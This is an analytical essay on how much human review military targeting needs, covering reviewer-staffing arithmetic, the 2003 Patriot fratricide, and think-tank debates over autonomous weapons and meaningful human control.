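US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The table shows how many people it would take to review that many targets.

| Time per target | Total time for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |
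| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

If each review took 30 minutes, an army would need 63 reviewers working eight hours each to finish in a day. That is well under half of the roughly 166 people the Pentagon had hired to reduce civilian harm before the cuts.

The first day was also exceptional. Over the first 38 days, US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, and 22 people sharing the work could spend half an hour on each target.

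In a planned war, people can review most of the first day's targets before the fighting starts. Three people could review 1,000 fixed sites in 21 working days. Their findings would go out of date, because a family might move into a building the week after someone checked it. Giving each site a second, five-minute check shortly before the attack would take 11 people one shift.

The staffing is therefore feasible, but some targets need more than half an hour of desk review. Suppose one target in ten needs four more hours of drone video to show who lives there. For 1,000 targets, that is 400 hours of flying, or about 17 drones in the air for a full day. An army may run out of drones before it runs out of reviewers, and would then have to postpone some attacks. As Wolf says, giving each reviewer more time means either hiring more reviewers or attacking fewer targets.

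Some attacks can't wait for a long review. If a rocket launcher will fire on a town in ten minutes, a half-hour review could lead to more deaths than it prevents. An incoming missile leaves even less time. One that skims the sea at 800 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 28 kilometres away will hit in 35 seconds. People can decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic defences and what those defences may shoot at, but they can't study each missile.

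### Control before the trigger

CNA argues that people should exercise control throughout the targeting cycle instead of relying on the person who fires the weapon. One of its examples is the American F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile. An operator switched the battery to a mode in which it could fire, and it fired automatically a few seconds later. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a US early-warning plane had already reported the jet as friendly. Safe corridors or use of that report could have saved the pilot without a better decision in the last seconds.

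CNA also cites a study of air attacks in Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft. The result surprised many people because drones have excellent cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames complicated chains of command and poor sharing of information, as in Uruzgan. The finding applies only to that period, but it is good evidence that a careful person with a clear picture can't make up for a bad process.

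A later CNA publication, *AI and Autonomy in War*, goes further and says there is no such thing as an autonomous weapon, because people's policies and processes surround every use of force. Deveraux similarly argues that humans always control autonomous weapons, since people design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to define the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control.

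This definition is too broad to be useful. The ten drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Bakhmut without a radio link would count as under human control, and so would almost any weapon that someone had built and launched. The definition could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because if the programmer, tester, planner and commander all share control, each can blame the others after a mistake.

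Deveraux proposes holding the commander who authorises a mission accountable for it, with compulsory investigations and perhaps a shared accident database like the Pentagon's for aviation. That gives one person a strong reason to ask questions before launch. It would be unfair to blame a commander for a hidden software fault, so the people who approved the software should be accountable for it. Marijan wants officers, operators and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent investigators can use.

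Early control also can't replace a check just before the attack, because the two catch different mistakes. A planner can correct an old map, while the pilot has no way of knowing that it's old. But the planner can't foresee that a shepherd will walk past, and the pilot may see him. According to CNA, the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks people will probably still need control over the final step.

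### Comparing the decisions

How much of a decision people can safely hand over to AI depends on how fast they must make it, whether they can undo a mistake, how many civilians are at risk, and how easily they can verify the target.

| Decision | Time available | Undoing a mistake | Civilians at risk | Verifying the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | Seconds | Impossible, but often costs only an interceptor | Few, apart from people in aircraft | Fairly easy from speed and path |
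| Attacking vehicles in open terrain | Minutes to hours | Impossible after impact | Usually few | Easy for tanks, hard for trucks |
| Attacking people in a city | Seconds in a firefight, often hours or days otherwise | Impossible after impact | Many | Very hard, since status can depend on conduct |
| Adding names or buildings to a target list | Usually hours to weeks | Possible until the attack | Depends on the target | Depends on the evidence |
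| Launching nuclear weapons | Minutes after a warning, otherwise longer | Impossible | Possibly millions | Alarms can be checked, intentions can't |

Deveraux calls automated missile defence a generally accepted necessity, and destroying a missile doesn't seem to harm anyone's dignity. The F/A-18 case is a reason to be stricter about aircraft. A person should approve an attack on anything that might have a crew, unless waiting would probably mean being hit.

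A nuclear warning may also leave only minutes, but few people would let software respond to it. A ship's defences may waste an interceptor or, at worst, shoot down an aircraft if they react to a false alarm, but a nuclear response to one could kill millions. A country with missile submarines at sea can also afford to wait, because the submarines would survive an attack on its land bases. Its leaders can name other people to take over if they are killed, which weakens the best argument for automation, that an enemy might kill them before they can respond.

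Software can reasonably propose names and buildings for a target list, because people can still remove them. That is safe only if reviewers have enough time to check each target, which an army could ensure by limiting the list to what its staff can check. Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each target could approve at most 160 in an eight-hour day. Commanders who wanted more targets would have to find more reviewers. The limit would leave some real enemies alone, and many would object to it for that reason, but they would have to show that attacking the missed targets would justify the extra mistakes.

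Attacks on vehicles in open terrain are more contested. CNA suggests trying autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or targets are distinctive, such as under water or against armoured vehicles, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the Red Cross, proposes limiting the types of targets these weapons attack and where armies use them. Deveraux says the Pentagon could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that look civilian. But he thinks allowing only a short list of easily recognised targets would make the weapons much less useful, and he would leave more decisions to commanders.

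Tanks have people inside, so anyone who objects to machines killing people but accepts a machine that targets tanks has to explain why the crew's dignity matters less. One possible answer is that a tank is plainly a weapon, so the machine isn't judging a person. But the crew still die, and they may have wanted to surrender. Deveraux quotes an article in which Sparrow concedes that robots could plausibly recognise surrender in several types of warfare, and that in some roles the question of surrender would seldom arise.

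CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a different moral case, based on protecting the lives of a force's own troops. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS wants robots to do the fighting while people move back to remote-control stations and eventually only supervise. Remote control already takes the crew out of the aircraft, so letting the machine choose its own targets adds much less protection, unless jamming makes remote control impossible or one person has to handle many drones at once.

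Even Arkin doesn't think machines are close to ready for attacks on people in cities. He said that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for fighting insurgents, who often live among civilians. Heyns gives the example of distinguishing a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes. Both men would leave that decision to a person for now, but they would need different things to change their minds. Good enough test results could persuade Arkin that a machine was ready, but not anyone who thinks it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, because that objection doesn't depend on how often the machine is right.
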